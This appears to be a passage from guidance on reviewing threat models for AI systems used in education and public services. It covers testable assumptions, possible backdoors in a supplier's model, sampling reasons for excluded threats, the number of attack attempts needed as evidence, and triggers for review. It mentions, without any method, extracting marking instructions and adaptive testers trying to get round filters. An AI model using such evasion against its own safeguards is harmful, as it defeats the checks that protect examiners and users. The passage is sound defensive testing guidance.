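**Are the assumptions specific enough to test?** "Attackers have limited resources" is too vague, but a tester can check "Students cannot see the marking instructions" by trying to extract them. The team should also ask what would happen if each assumption were wrong. If the supplier's model might contain a backdoor and the provider has no way to find out, the team should record this as a residual risk and name the person who accepted it.

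**Does every excluded threat have a reason?** "Unlikely" isn't a reason unless the team explains why. "The model has no tools and its output goes only to the examiner" is one. A reviewer doesn't need to read all the reasons. If one in ten is bad, a random sample of 20 has a

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

chance of including at least one. This only checks threats that the team considered. To look for others, the team can ask somebody who knows the users but didn't work on the threat model, such as an examiner or a housing officer, to spend an hour trying to think of a serious threat. If that person finds one, the team should go back to work.

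**Is there evidence that the measures work?** A description of a filter isn't evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 299 independent attempts without a single success, because

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

These attempts count as evidence only if they resemble what a real attacker would try. A tester who knows how the filter works and tries to get round it provides better evidence than one who replays old prompts from the internet. The contents list of prEN 18282 has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and a test report should state those assumptions whether or not the final standard requires it.

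**Which events will force a review, and who will notice them?** Whoever approves new tools or other changes to the system should have to check the threat model first. Somebody also has to be responsible for following events outside the organisation, such as an attack on a similar product or a new edition of a catalogue. The team should decide in advance what to do with the system during a review. For an agent that can delete exam records, the sensible choice is usually to switch off deletion until the review is finished.
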